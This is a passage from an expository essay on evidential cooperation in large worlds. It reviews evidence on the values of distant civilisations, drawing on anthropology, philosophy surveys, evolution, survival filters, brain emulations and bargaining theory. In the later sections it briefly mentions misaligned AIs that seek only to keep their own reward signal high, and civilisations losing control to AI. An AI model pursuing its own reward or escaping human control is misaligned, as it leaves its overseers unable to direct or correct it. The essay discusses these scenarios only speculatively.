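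The table compares the shares of societies in which human coders found approval of each behaviour with the shares predicted from word counts.

| Behaviour | Human coders, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word counts also include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
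| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

Word counts are a crude measure of approval, because the word "clan" adds to the family score even when a paragraph disapproves of clans. Among the paragraphs that humans had already coded, the method identified 110 of the 138 that expressed family values but also flagged 469 that did not. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how common the values are. The larger sample therefore adds less support for the original result than its size suggests.

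They also found apparent exceptions by reading some of the paragraphs. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting and admired great healers instead of warriors. One anthropologist reported that the Navajo felt no moral obligation to return a favour, but another reported that they insisted on repaying every debt. Bedouin, Greek and Pashtun sources described daring thefts as admirable. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between values, for instance when courage outweighs respect for property. This may be right, but a theory that can explain both approval and disapproval of theft is harder to refute.

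Neither study treats its societies as having developed separately. Neighbouring societies borrow customs, and distant ones may inherit them from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues chose their sample to reduce it but accept that they did not remove it. Even if 60 societies had never influenced one another, only their cultures would be independent, because their members would still belong to one species.

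### From rules of conduct to wishes for the world

A helper also needs to know how strongly people hold each value, because two civilisations could approve of all seven behaviours and still want very different worlds. The 60-society study couldn't measure this strength, but Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group, that others did the reverse, and that some valued revenge above keeping the peace.

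The seven behaviours may also be means to something else. People might respect property because it prevents fights, and defer to chiefs because somebody has to make decisions. A helper who filled a region with carefully guarded property would do little for someone who mainly wanted peace. Loyalty raises a further problem, because a woman loyal to her own clan may want distant people to be loyal to theirs, or she may care only about her clan, in which case nobody elsewhere can help her.

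The list also leaves out a good deal. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the 60-society study, observes that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that hitting someone without provocation seems wrong in every community. Disgust at bestiality is hard to explain as disapproval of a bad cooperator. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. Bloom adds that some of his utilitarian friends think family ties have no special moral weight, and that anarchist communities would reject deference to superiors. People with unusual views like these could be overrepresented among cooperators.

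### What people want a future society to be like

Research on how people judge other societies comes closer to what a helper needs. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies in which a total of 595 participants imagined society in 2050 after a particular change. In the first three studies, the change was limiting climate change, relaxing abortion laws or legalising marijuana. In the other five, a religious group had become more powerful or numerous.

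Participants then rated how the future society would differ from today's. The ratings covered social problems such as crime and inequality, progress in areas such as education and technology, people's values, and people's character, including their warmth, competence and morality. The researchers compared these ratings with participants' present attitudes, such as whether they would act on climate change or vote for a Muslim politician.

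Expected benevolence, meaning how caring and moral participants thought people in the future society would be, was the only reliable predictor across these subjects. Expectations about competence, social problems and progress mattered in a few cases or not at all. Participants could expect a society to improve in some ways and get worse in others. For instance, they thought people in a more atheist society would be less friendly but more competent.

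If people judge alien civilisations in the same way, helpers should try to make people in their own region kinder and more honest, and worry less about making them richer or cleverer. Oesterheld finds this surprising because he knows of no moral philosophers who explicitly defend a "virtue consequentialism" that judges outcomes by how virtuous people become. He thinks the findings would significantly change what ECL recommends to a utilitarian, unless they are wrong or humans are atypical.

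He regards the findings as an illustration rather than a guide to action, for three reasons. The researchers did not ask participants to rate the overall welfare of each future society, so participants may have valued kind people because kindness makes everyone better off. Results in social psychology often fail to replicate or to apply in new settings. People may also judge an alien civilisation differently from their own society in 2050.

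The direction of influence is uncertain too. Expecting kinder people may lead someone to support a policy, but someone who already supports it may be inclined to imagine kinder people. The studies in the series averaged about 74 participants, so a typical one could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.3 or more. Expectations about progress or crime may therefore have had smaller effects that the researchers missed.

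Oesterheld cites four related papers, published between 2012 and 2015, with similar findings on other policies. Bain co-wrote three of them, so they are not fully independent confirmation. Bain and colleagues' results don't show that benevolence alone motivates people, because other expectations also mattered in a few of the cases they studied.

Benevolence is also a vague goal. Oesterheld notes that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would probably disagree about what a caring and moral person does. If a helper created a society she considered benevolent, each might find it seriously lacking.

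According to Oesterheld's summary of research by the psychologists Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri, thinking abstractly made people care less about loyalty, authority and purity, the moral foundations most closely tied to a particular group. If people think about distant civilisations abstractly, they may mostly want those civilisations to be caring and fair, whatever their other rules. This would make a helper's task easier, because care and fairness require less knowledge of local customs than purity does. But this inference assumes that distance makes people think abstractly, and the evidence for that is now weak. A simpler reason to give less weight to loyalty and authority is that many people want them only for their own family, church or country.

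### How philosophers answer Newcomb's problem

All this research concerns humans in general, but ECL depends on the values of cooperators. Almost nobody on Earth reasons superrationally about distant civilisations, so Oesterheld looks at groups whose members seem likely to accept the arguments for doing so. A common indicator is how someone answers Newcomb's problem, in which they take either both boxes or only the one whose contents depend on a prediction of their choice. One-boxers, who take only that box, usually treat their choice as evidence about its contents, much as cooperators treat theirs as evidence about what others will do.

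The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem and other philosophical questions. Oesterheld reports which answers correlated most strongly with their choice in Newcomb's problem, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Philosophers who would take one box were more likely to regard their own work as Wittgensteinian (0.15) and to deny that the mind is purely physical (0.14). Those who would take both boxes were more likely to believe that no moment is objectively the present (0.14), to reject communitarianism, a political view that stresses community (0.13), and to be atheists (0.13). Oesterheld omits correlations with answers to the trolley problem because they were too weak.

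These correlations are all weak. A correlation of 0.15 means that one answer accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. For comparison, PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists a correlation of 0.56 between believing in moral facts and believing that moral judgements can be true or false. Because Oesterheld was looking at the strongest correlations for Newcomb's problem, chance may also have exaggerated some of them.

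The 2020 survey covered more philosophers and 100 questions instead of 30. A reader of *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* compiled a list of groups in which one-boxers were at least as common as two-boxers. Of all the philosophers who chose one of the two answers, about 44 per cent took one box. The figure was 56 per cent among communitarians (84 one-boxers and 67 two-boxers) and 53 per cent among virtue ethicists (112 and 100). Those who think it acceptable to eat meat and other animal products were evenly divided, with 168 on each side.

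Communitarians leaned towards one box in both surveys. This might reflect their values, but one reply to the list guessed that philosophers with weaker ties to the analytic tradition may be more likely to take one box. Another reply suggested that virtue ethicists take one box because leaving the other is less greedy. Someone who takes one box for that reason wouldn't necessarily accept ECL, so a one-boxer is not always a potential cooperator.

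People outside philosophy may be more open to one-boxing than professional philosophers are. *Newcomb's Problem*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, recounts that Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem in 1969, found the people he asked almost evenly divided. In 1974, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in answers, or 74 per cent, took one box. Those readers chose to write in, so they may not be typical even of the magazine's audience.

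### Communities that already reason this way

Oesterheld considers two overlapping communities more promising than philosophers. One gathers around LessWrong, a website about rationality that Yudkowsky founded, and the related blog Slate Star Codex. The other is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In surveys of LessWrong users in 2012 and 2013, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one. In the 2009 survey, most users said they would cooperate with one another in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

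Surveys of these communities between 2009 and 2016 found that many members were consequentialists, only a few per cent were conservatives, and members cared much more about animals than most people in Western countries. If these members were typical of cooperators elsewhere, the compromise utility function would give considerable weight to animal welfare and much less to authority and tradition.

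But the one-boxers on LessWrong don't resemble those in the surveys of philosophers. Among philosophers, one-boxing correlates slightly with theism, virtue ethics and acceptance of eating meat. LessWrong users are mostly atheists, and many are consequentialists who worry about animals. Carl Shulman observed in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* that theists and LessWrong users favour one box while philosophers and atheists favour two. People who agree on Newcomb's problem evidently needn't share a morality. This supports Oesterheld's view that agents with very different values can share a decision theory, but it also means that a helper can't infer a cooperator's values from her decision theory.

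The combination of decision theory and ethics found on LessWrong may be largely an accident of history, which Oesterheld calls path dependence. Yudkowsky wrote influentially about both subjects, and two decision theories that support superrationality grew out of discussions on the site. Members also tend to see rationality as achieving one's goals, and many think about how to give goals to an artificial intelligence. Someone who joined for one of these subjects would encounter the others. If a virtue ethicist interested in Newcomb's problem had founded the site, its members might have had the same decision theory but a different morality.

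A thousand LessWrong users don't provide a thousand independent observations of what cooperators value, because they read the same essays and persuaded one another. Humans are likewise not independent observations of civilisations, however many of us there are. In another civilisation, even one very like ours, the idea of cooperating across a multiverse might have spread from a monastery or a school of economists.

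### Which differences would recur elsewhere

Some differences between cooperators and their neighbours may come from the content of ECL rather than from local history. Oesterheld suggests several:

- ECL is a strange idea with no obvious use in daily life, so it should appeal most to curious, open-minded people who enjoy philosophy for its own sake.
- People who think of goals as utility functions can more easily see that they have preferences about distant regions. Economists who study games, researchers in artificial intelligence and some ethicists may therefore be overrepresented.
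- People whose values differ greatly from those of their society have more to gain from cooperation in general.
- People who want something that requires coordination, such as having each theorem proved once somewhere, have an additional reason to be interested.

These mechanisms don't depend on Yudkowsky or any other feature of Earth's history, so they could operate in many civilisations. However, they are better evidence about temperament than about values. Curiosity makes people more likely to examine a strange argument, but a curious person may be a utilitarian, a theologian or a sadist. The tendencies can also conflict. Oesterheld notes that people who see themselves as similar to others, and so might readily believe that their decisions correlate with strangers' decisions, may be more likely to be conservative. But the communities he surveyed contain hardly any conservatives.

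A modest difference in how readily people accept ECL could have a large effect on which values cooperators hold. Suppose 10 per cent of a civilisation cares strongly about animals, and these people are five times as likely as everyone else to become cooperators. They would then make up about 36 per cent of the cooperators. A helper who relied on the values of the whole population would greatly underestimate how much cooperators care about animals.

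The effect might shrink as the idea spread. Oesterheld compares today's superrationalists with computer users in 1970, who needed technical skills that most people lacked. As computers became easier to use, ordinary users outnumbered them. The first people to accept ECL may likewise have an unusual taste for obscure thought experiments, while later ones may accept it because friends or teachers do. If people who care about animals became only one and a half times as likely as others to cooperate, their share of cooperators in the example would fall from 36 to 14 per cent, close to their share of the population.

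Oesterheld thinks it very unlikely that ECL will ever become as widespread as computers, but he expects that the average cooperator may eventually be more like an ordinary person than the present sample suggests. But if early adopters decide how their civilisation will use its resources before the idea becomes popular, their values could affect the compromise more than those of the many people who join later.

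## What evolution, culture and survival suggest about distant values

Humanity is little more than one observation, so a helper also needs to ask which human values biological and cultural evolution would produce again on other planets. Oesterheld points out that, on conventional views of physics, almost everyone in the multiverse either evolved or descends from someone who did. In principle, a good enough theory of these processes could work out every civilisation's values without starting from humans, but he thinks their outcomes are probably very difficult to predict.

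### What natural selection would repeat

In *Darwin's Aliens* (2017), the biologist Samuel Levin and colleagues argue that natural selection is the only known process that makes organisms look designed for a purpose, so complex aliens must have evolved by it too. On Earth, complex life arose through a few major transitions in which separate organisms joined to form a new one, as single cells did when they formed bodies. Selection favours such a merger only if the parts' interests coincide, for instance because all the cells in a body descend from one cell. Levin and colleagues therefore expect complex aliens to consist of nested parts with ways of preventing conflict between them. This prediction doesn't depend on carbon or DNA, but a helper can learn more from it about how aliens are built than about what they want.

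Theories of why organisms help one another come closer to values. The best established is kin selection. According to W. D. Hamilton's rule of 1964, selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

Here c is the helper's loss in reproductive success, b is the relative's gain, and r is how closely related they are (1/2 for human siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). The rule should hold wherever offspring inherit traits, so it strongly predicts that evolved beings who live among their relatives will favour them, though it doesn't predict one particular kind of family feeling. In a colony of clones, r is 1, so selection favours any help that gives the relative more than the helper loses.

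Reciprocity can lead unrelated individuals to help each other, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971. If w is the chance that the recipient returns an equal favour, helping benefits the helper on average when wb > c, where b is the gain from receiving a favour and c is the loss from doing one. This requires individuals to meet repeatedly and remember who helped them, which rules out many species. But a civilisation needs strangers to work together unless its members are near-clones, so reciprocity is probably more common among civilisations than among species. Where reciprocity evolves, we should expect gratitude and anger at cheats. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who can return a favour.

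Group living supports only a vague prediction about a species' values. Animals that depend on a group need some way to settle disputes, and if they can talk, they will probably have rules. But loyalty to the group may come with hostility to outsiders. In Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles's 2007 simulations of early human groups, neither self-sacrifice for the group nor hostility to outsiders did well alone, but the two could evolve together.

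All three processes mainly explain near values. No organism's reproduction has ever depended on what it wanted for another galaxy, so selection can't have shaped such wishes directly. A stranger's far values must come from culture, or from extending feelings that evolved for family and neighbours to distant places. A helper therefore has good reason to think that the stranger loves her own offspring and resents being cheated, but much less reason to think that the stranger wants distant children loved or distant cheats punished.

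### Bees with a conscience

Charles Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours, though its conscience might differ from ours. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined people raised in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought unmarried women would feel a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

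The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to "a milder solution of the population question". Darwin quoted him in the second edition but doubted this, because many human societies had practised infanticide. They disagreed about idealised preferences. Sidgwick expected intelligence to soften the instinct, whereas Darwin thought intelligent beings might well keep it.

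In a 1985 essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, the philosopher Michael Ruse asked what Darwinism implies about the morality of extraterrestrials. He regarded human morality as an adaptation, so beings with a different evolutionary history need not share its rules. The rule against rape depends on how a species reproduces. It would not apply to a species that released its eggs and sperm into the sea, although its members might still object to using force against one another. In 1986, Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that an alien species might regard cannibalism or incest as highly moral.

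These examples suggest that attitudes that solve a problem for almost any social species are more likely to recur than rules tied to one kind of body or family. Darwin's bees have a sense of duty, as humans do, but their duties are different. A helper who knew only that the bees had a conscience might appal them by protecting their brothers and fertile daughters.

Reflection on evolution might also change what strangers value. As Dale and Saad explain in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that discredits them. If strangers accept such arguments, they may be most likely to abandon the values that a helper can most easily predict from evolution.

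### Testing evolutionary stories

Oesterheld warns against telling just-so stories about why some human practice must be universal. The term comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. For example, someone could explain why humans help strangers by saying that helpers gained a good reputation, but could also have explained the opposite behaviour, attacking strangers, by saying that strangers were competitors.

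Suppose a clever writer can find a plausible story for 90 per cent of the values that selection tends to produce, and for 80 per cent of those it doesn't. If a helper is 50 per cent confident that selection tends to produce a certain value, hearing such a story should raise her confidence to only about 53 per cent.

A prediction provides better evidence if it could have failed, and other social species allow such a test. If extreme cooperation depends on close kinship, insect societies with sterile workers should have begun in species whose females mated with only one male, because their offspring are most closely related. In 2008, William Hughes and colleagues studied mating in 267 species of bees, wasps and ants. In all eight lineages where such societies had evolved separately, the ancestral females mated with a single male. These eight origins are much closer to being independent observations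 than eight human societies would be, though they all involve insects on one planet.

Other comparisons show that group living determines little about how a species behaves. Chimpanzees and bonobos both live in groups and share a recent common ancestor. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities, and counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos. Researchers have watched chimpanzees for longer, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

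Tests like these can improve a helper's predictions about how aliens treat their families and neighbours. But they can't directly check predictions about far values, because no other species on Earth seems to have opinions about distant civilisations.

### Does moral change follow common paths?

Oesterheld expects cooperators to resemble other intelligent agents biologically but thinks they may well differ culturally. If all cultures tend to develop in similar ways, a helper might predict the values of older civilisations from the direction human values have moved. But she will learn little about their values from human history if moral change depends mostly on chance.

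Social organisation seems to develop along a common path. In 2018, Peter Turchin and colleagues analysed 414 societies that existed in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. Population, layers of government, writing and other features tended to increase together, so closely that a single dimension accounted for about three quarters of the variation.

Some values may change along with these institutions. In a study published in 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 populations, including hunter-gatherers and herders, play games in which they divided money with an anonymous partner. People who bought more of their food in markets tended to make fairer offers. If trade with strangers encourages fairness towards them, the same could happen on any planet with markets. But people used to markets may also understand a game about money more easily.

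Evidence on religion has proved less reliable. A 2019 paper in *Nature* concluded that gods who punish wrongdoing appear only after societies have become large and complex. Critics showed that this result depended on treating missing records as evidence that there were no such gods, and the researchers retracted the paper in 2021.

Surveys of present-day values suggest that societies' values move in a common direction but still reflect local history. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker found in 2000, using data from 65 societies, that economic development tends to go with greater tolerance and trust. But historically Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian societies still differed after allowing for their wealth. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev found, using surveys from 76 countries, that values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western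 countries moved away from the rest.

Historians also disagree about how much particular moral changes depended on chance. Christopher Leslie Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British campaign against the slave trade owed much to the crisis caused by the American Revolution. Without that crisis, the campaign might have come much later or taken a different form.

On this evidence, a helper can predict the institutions of other civilisations with more confidence than their morals.

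### Civilisations that die early or stay at home

A value could be common among civilisations and still shape very little of the multiverse if the civilisations that hold it tend to die out early. Oesterheld discusses this in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, starting from the Fermi paradox. Our galaxy is so large and old that many civilisations should apparently have arisen, but we see no sign of them. One possible explanation is that at least one step from lifeless matter to a space-colonising civilisation is very rarely completed. The economist Robin Hanson calls this the Great Filter.

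An early difficult step, such as the formation of the first cells, mainly makes civilisations rare. A late one can also change which values are common among the survivors, and Oesterheld gives several examples.

| Late obstacle | Which civilisations gain influence |
|---|---|
| War with weapons of mass destruction | Peaceful ones |
| Resource depletion, global warming or dangerous technology | Careful ones that are good at coordinating |
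| No interest in colonising space | Adventurous ones |
| Asteroids and supernovae | None in particular |
| Catastrophes that change a civilisation's values without destroying it | Those that avoid them, and those that emerge with new values |
| Loss of control over artificial intelligence | Peaceful, careful and well-coordinated ones |

The last two affect which values have power, but they can't explain the Fermi paradox, because a changed civilisation or an uncontrolled AI could still colonise space.

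Suppose that a warlike and a peaceful value system are equally common among young civilisations, but 10 per cent of the warlike civilisations survive and 50 per cent of the peaceful ones do. The survivors then stand at 1 to 5. If each peaceful survivor also controls ten times as many resources as a warlike one, the resources of the two groups stand at 1 to 50. (Whether the compromise utility function should follow resources is a separate question.)

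The effect is usually weaker than this, because survival depends on what civilisations do, which may be only loosely connected to what they value. Suppose instead that 50 per cent of civilisations with a world government survive, compared with 10 per cent of those without one. If 60 per cent of art-loving civilisations and 40 per cent of honour-loving ones have a world government, then 34 per cent of the art lovers and 26 per cent of the honour lovers survive. Civilisations with a world government are five times as likely to survive as those without, but art lovers are only about 1.3 times as likely to survive as honour lovers. It is also hard to say which values go with survival. Oesterheld lists both democracy and global authoritarianism as traits that might accompany peace.

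Nobody knows how strong late filters are. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* assumes that the share of civilisations that colonise space is between 1 in 10,000 and 1, with every factor of ten equally likely. This makes the median share 1 per cent and the average about 11 per cent, which one commenter considered too pessimistic. If nearly every civilisation colonises space, late filters can't have changed the distribution of values much.

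### Values that spread

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) argues that, among civilisations that reach space, those with the most territory will tend to hold values that encourage expansion. Other things being equal, a civilisation that values spreading for its own sake should spread further than one that regards colonising as a kind of pollution.

Buhler distinguishes selection between civilisations from selection within them. Settlers at the edge of an expanding civilisation may compete for new territory, and those who care most about reaching it first will tend to win. He thinks this competition would have a much greater effect than competition between civilisations, unless a civilisation fixes its values before the competition within it begins. Advanced AI could speed up this selection. He also cites Hanson's view that humans today are unusually free to value almost anything,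 a freedom that later competition may take away.

He is unsure how strong these effects are. The objection he takes most seriously is that agents with very different goals all have reason to colonise first and pursue those goals later. Carl Shulman illustrated this in 2012 with two civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want many people to lead rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can send out probes as fast as the Locusts do and start building happy societies once there is nothing left to claim.

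Their probes would have to carry instructions about what to do afterwards, but the instructions might slow the probes by only a trillionth. After ten billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind probes without them. Over an unlimited distance, even this lag would eventually matter, but the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. The plan requires patience and a way to keep the probes' goals from changing on the journey.

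One commenter on Buhler's post said that if good propulsion lets everyone travel close to the speed of light, slightly and extremely expansionist civilisations will spread at about the same rate. Another commenter thought that selection was extremely weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them, because strong selection requires many diverse agents to compete for a long time. Buhler replied that the race for space has not begun, so we can't infer what would happen later from the weak selection visible on Earth today. He thought settlers who insist on expanding safely would either lose to those who don't or have to drop that requirement.

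A further comment describes a case where a civilisation couldn't postpone acting on its values. If the only route to mature technology involved creating programs that suffer, any civilisation that refused to create them would fall behind, whereas with many routes it could choose another. Buhler suspects more generally that the most powerful civilisations won't care much about suffering. If he were right, preventing suffering would please a smaller share of the most powerful agents than human values suggest.

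*The Convergent Path to the Stars* describes a series of races in which the winner takes almost everything, along with evolutionary pressures and filters, and concludes that these should narrow the range of values we expect in those who shape space-faring civilisations. This would make a helper's task easier if it narrowed the range of things civilisations want to do with their territory once they have it. But competition for territory mostly affects how they behave while they expand. Two civilisations might expand in exactly the same way, then fill their galaxies with different things, such as art or mathematics.

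### Emulated brains

Evolved beings may eventually run on computers as whole-brain emulations. Hanson calls them "ems" and argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that they would soon outcompete biological humans, because they would be cheap to copy and could think faster. Oesterheld asks in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* whether ems would reason superrationally and what they would value.

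He thinks ems would take non-causal decision theories more seriously than humans do. Someone could copy an em 19 times and have all twenty actually play the donation game. Ems would also often work with recent copies of themselves, so they would have practical reasons to think about correlated decisions. If so, a population of ems might contain many more cooperators than the same number of biological humans, and em values would be more common among cooperators than among civilisations in general.

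Oesterheld's predictions about those values, mostly taken from Hanson, include the following:

- Ems would have no reason to farm animals, so they might find it easier to care about them.
- Ems who refused to make short-lived copies of themselves would lose work to those who agreed. The survivors might mind less about the death of one copy and care more about its whole clan of copies.
- Ems would probably suffer little, which might make them less concerned about the suffering of others.
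- They would depend less on the natural environment and so might care less about preserving it.
- They would be poorer than people in rich countries today and might return to the values of farming societies, such as self-control, religion and respect for authority.

Some of these predictions conflict. Hanson expects people with farming values to be less bothered by violence towards animals, whereas the end of farming should make ems care about animals more. Oesterheld also expects space to lose some of its appeal, because a ten-year voyage would feel like 10,000 years to an em running at a thousand times human speed. Ems could slow down or pause during the trip, but if they stay at home instead, they may shape less of the multiverse than we would expect from their numbers.

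Oesterheld warns that such arguments should shift a helper's probabilities by single percentage points at most. A helper who thought it 50 per cent likely that a distant civilisation cares about animals might raise this to 52 per cent on learning that it consists of ems, a change too small to affect many decisions.

### AIs with goals of their own

Oesterheld expects many long-lived civilisations to create superintelligent AI, because evolved minds are hard to maintain and improve. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld says the values of such AIs would depend mainly on what their creators want and what their creators know how to build. Some civilisations will probably fail to give an AI their own values, or will settle for a simpler approximation. Some failures would produce an AI that cares little about distant places, for instance because it only wants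 to keep its own reward signal high.

Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's post, describes natural selection, culture and filters as stages that narrow an even spread of possible values. AI could undo some of this narrowing. He expects the goals of misaligned AIs, whose values differ greatly from what their creators intended, to be spread more evenly over everything an agent could want.

Suppose 60 per cent of evolved civilisations hold some value, and half of all civilisations lose control to AIs that don't hold it. The share of civilisations where that value prevails falls to 30 per cent, so a favour based on it reaches half as many recipients. But if the AIs' goals are spread across millions of possibilities, each of those goals is far less common than the evolved value, which remains the best target. If instead many AIs hold similar crude versions of their creators' values, those versions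 could be common enough to matter.

A helper also has less reason to serve AIs if their decisions correlate only weakly with hers, and Oesterheld thinks the correlation may be significantly weaker than with evolved minds. A superintelligent AI might know human behaviour in such detail that its own choices would give it no further evidence about what humans choose. But he thinks that AIs will probably consider superrationality before they learn so much, and that they should then commit themselves to cooperating. On balance, he favours trying to cooperate with them.

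Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, tried in 2023 to put rough numbers on these considerations. He began with evolved civilisations whose values concern the whole universe, and asked how much their values overlap with his own. He gives a one in three chance that his values will turn out to be fairly simple, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, in which case about a third of those civilisations would want the same thing. Otherwise he would value benefits to them at about 10 per cent of benefits to his own values. The average overlap, f, is

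f = (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.18

Even without ECL, he would therefore value a benefit to a random evolved civilisation at 18 per cent of an equal benefit to his own values. He then guesses that his decisions influence civilisations that don't share his values a third as much, in the evidential sense, as those that do. ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by

1 + (1/3) × (1 − f)/f ≈ 2.5

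This raises the 18 per cent to about 45 per cent. Finnveden calls his numbers terrible, and suspects that with further thought he would arrive at a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

The guess of one third matters a great deal, because if the ratio were one thirtieth, the multiplier would fall to about 1.15 and ECL would hardly change what he should do for strangers. One source he cites on the ratio is a blog post that recommends acting as if one's decisions correlate with those of many agents who aren't exact copies. A reader objected that such agents might still share one's values, so the recommendation doesn't favour helping agents with different values.

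Including misaligned AIs makes little difference to his result. He doesn't expect them to control many more civilisations than evolved values do, and he sees less reason to cooperate with them, so he thinks including them would at most double the value of helping distant civilisations in general. But cooperation with AIs might matter in other ways. Finnveden suggests in *Implications of ECL* that it could be valuable to build AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it still has certain desirable inclinations and values. He finds the subject "very gnarly". CLR's *Overview* lists his post on the subject, *Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?*, among the work of 2023. Benefiting those AIs directly would require predicting what goals AIs end up with when alignment fails on other planets, and biology offers little evidence about that.

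Later work gives more reason to consider AIs. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom considers powerful agents whose preferences or agreements might set norms on a cosmic scale, and presumes that they have superintelligent AI. If he is right, even civilisations that keep their evolved values will probably act on those values largely through AI. Chi and Aldred conclude that it may be important to make AI cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not it shares its makers' values. The makers wouldn't have to know the values of distant AIs, but their own AI would eventually have to learn them.

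## Acting on values that are only partly known

Someone who takes all this evidence into account still has only rough odds on a few widespread values and knows almost nothing about the rest. Oesterheld considers the objection that we should serve only our own values because we will never know how common any other value system is. His reply has four steps.

1. If cooperators' decisions correlate, an agent does best by her own values across the multiverse when she maximises the compromise utility function in her own region. This remains true when she has to estimate that function.
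2. Uncertainty therefore favours her own values only if they are the one large term in her estimate.
3. But she doesn't know how common her own values are elsewhere, either. People on Earth disagree, so whatever she values, some other value systems are probably about as common.
4. Her values have no special claim to a large weight, so serving only them is a poor way to maximise the compromise.

He concedes that an agent from a planet where everyone shared her values would have good reason to give little weight to any other particular value system.

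The reply shows that not knowing others' values is no argument for serving one's own, but it leaves open whose values the agent should serve instead. Her own values also have the advantage that she knows what they are, which the third step leaves out. Suppose she thinks that 5 per cent of cooperators share her values and another 5 per cent share her neighbour's, and that half of what she does for her neighbour's values fails. Effort spent on her own values then adds twice as much to the compromise as the same effort spent on her neighbour's. She can't aim at the values of the remaining 90 per cent.

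She should therefore serve her own values unless she can do more than twice as much for her neighbour's. In Oesterheld's first illustration, an agent gives up 1 to provide others with 100, which easily meets this condition. His reply justifies favours that require little sacrifice much better than it justifies a general shift of effort towards strangers.

### Choosing the weights

Even knowing all the cooperators' values wouldn't settle how much each should count. Equal weights would not be neutral, because utility functions have no natural unit, and those that happened to use the largest numbers would dominate the sum.

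One solution Oesterheld suggests is to rescale the functions so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how widely a function's values are spread across the possible outcomes. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended this method in 2020. They showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, it makes everyone equally likely to change which option wins.

Treutlein objects that the method can leave a cooperator worse off than it would be without a compromise. In his example, each of two players has a favourite action and an alternative.

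| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | Favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative | Favourite | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Favourite | Alternative | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Alternative | Alternative | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The two players' payoffs already have the same variance, so the method recommends the outcome with the highest sum. Player 1 gives up 1 so that player 2 can gain 3, and gets nothing back because player 2 has no way to benefit her.

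Player 1 might accept this arrangement if she had to choose before learning which player she was. Treutlein replies that agents always have some prior beliefs about their position, and that rational agents will join only if they expect to gain, given those beliefs.

Weights could also depend on power. Oesterheld notes that compromises usually work this way, so a superrational billionaire would count for orders of magnitude more than a superrational beggar. In the earlier example of civilisations that survive a late filter, peaceful values would outweigh warlike ones by 50 to 1 if weights followed resources, but only 5 to 1 if they followed numbers.

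Oesterheld acknowledges that most people would consider weighting by power unethical. It makes more sense as a term of trade than as a view about who matters, since an agent who contributes a lot and gets little back has a reason to leave. Preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences, would give the beggar more weight. It would also count young children, animals and committed causal decision theorists, whom ECL gives no one a reason to help.

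### Bargaining without negotiators

Treutlein prefers to choose a fair outcome directly and work out the weights from it. He treats ECL as a bargaining problem, defined by the outcomes the players could achieve together and the outcome if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point. Distant civilisations can't negotiate, but if bargaining theory singles out one solution, they might all expect one another to choose it. Game theorists call such a solution a focal point, or Schelling point.

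In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place, so x units spent on them in one place give him a utility of √(2x) from that place.

If both serve only themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. The last unit Bob spends at home does little for him, but the first unit Alice spent on his goals would do a lot. Unless both spend the same amount on Bob's goals, one of them could do better without the other doing worse. If each spends x on his goals, Alice gets 15 − 2x and Bob gets 2√(2x). Both do better than they would alone for any x between 1.25 and 2.5, so they still need to settle on a value for x.

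The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the players' gains:

(5 − 2x) × (2√(2x) − √10)

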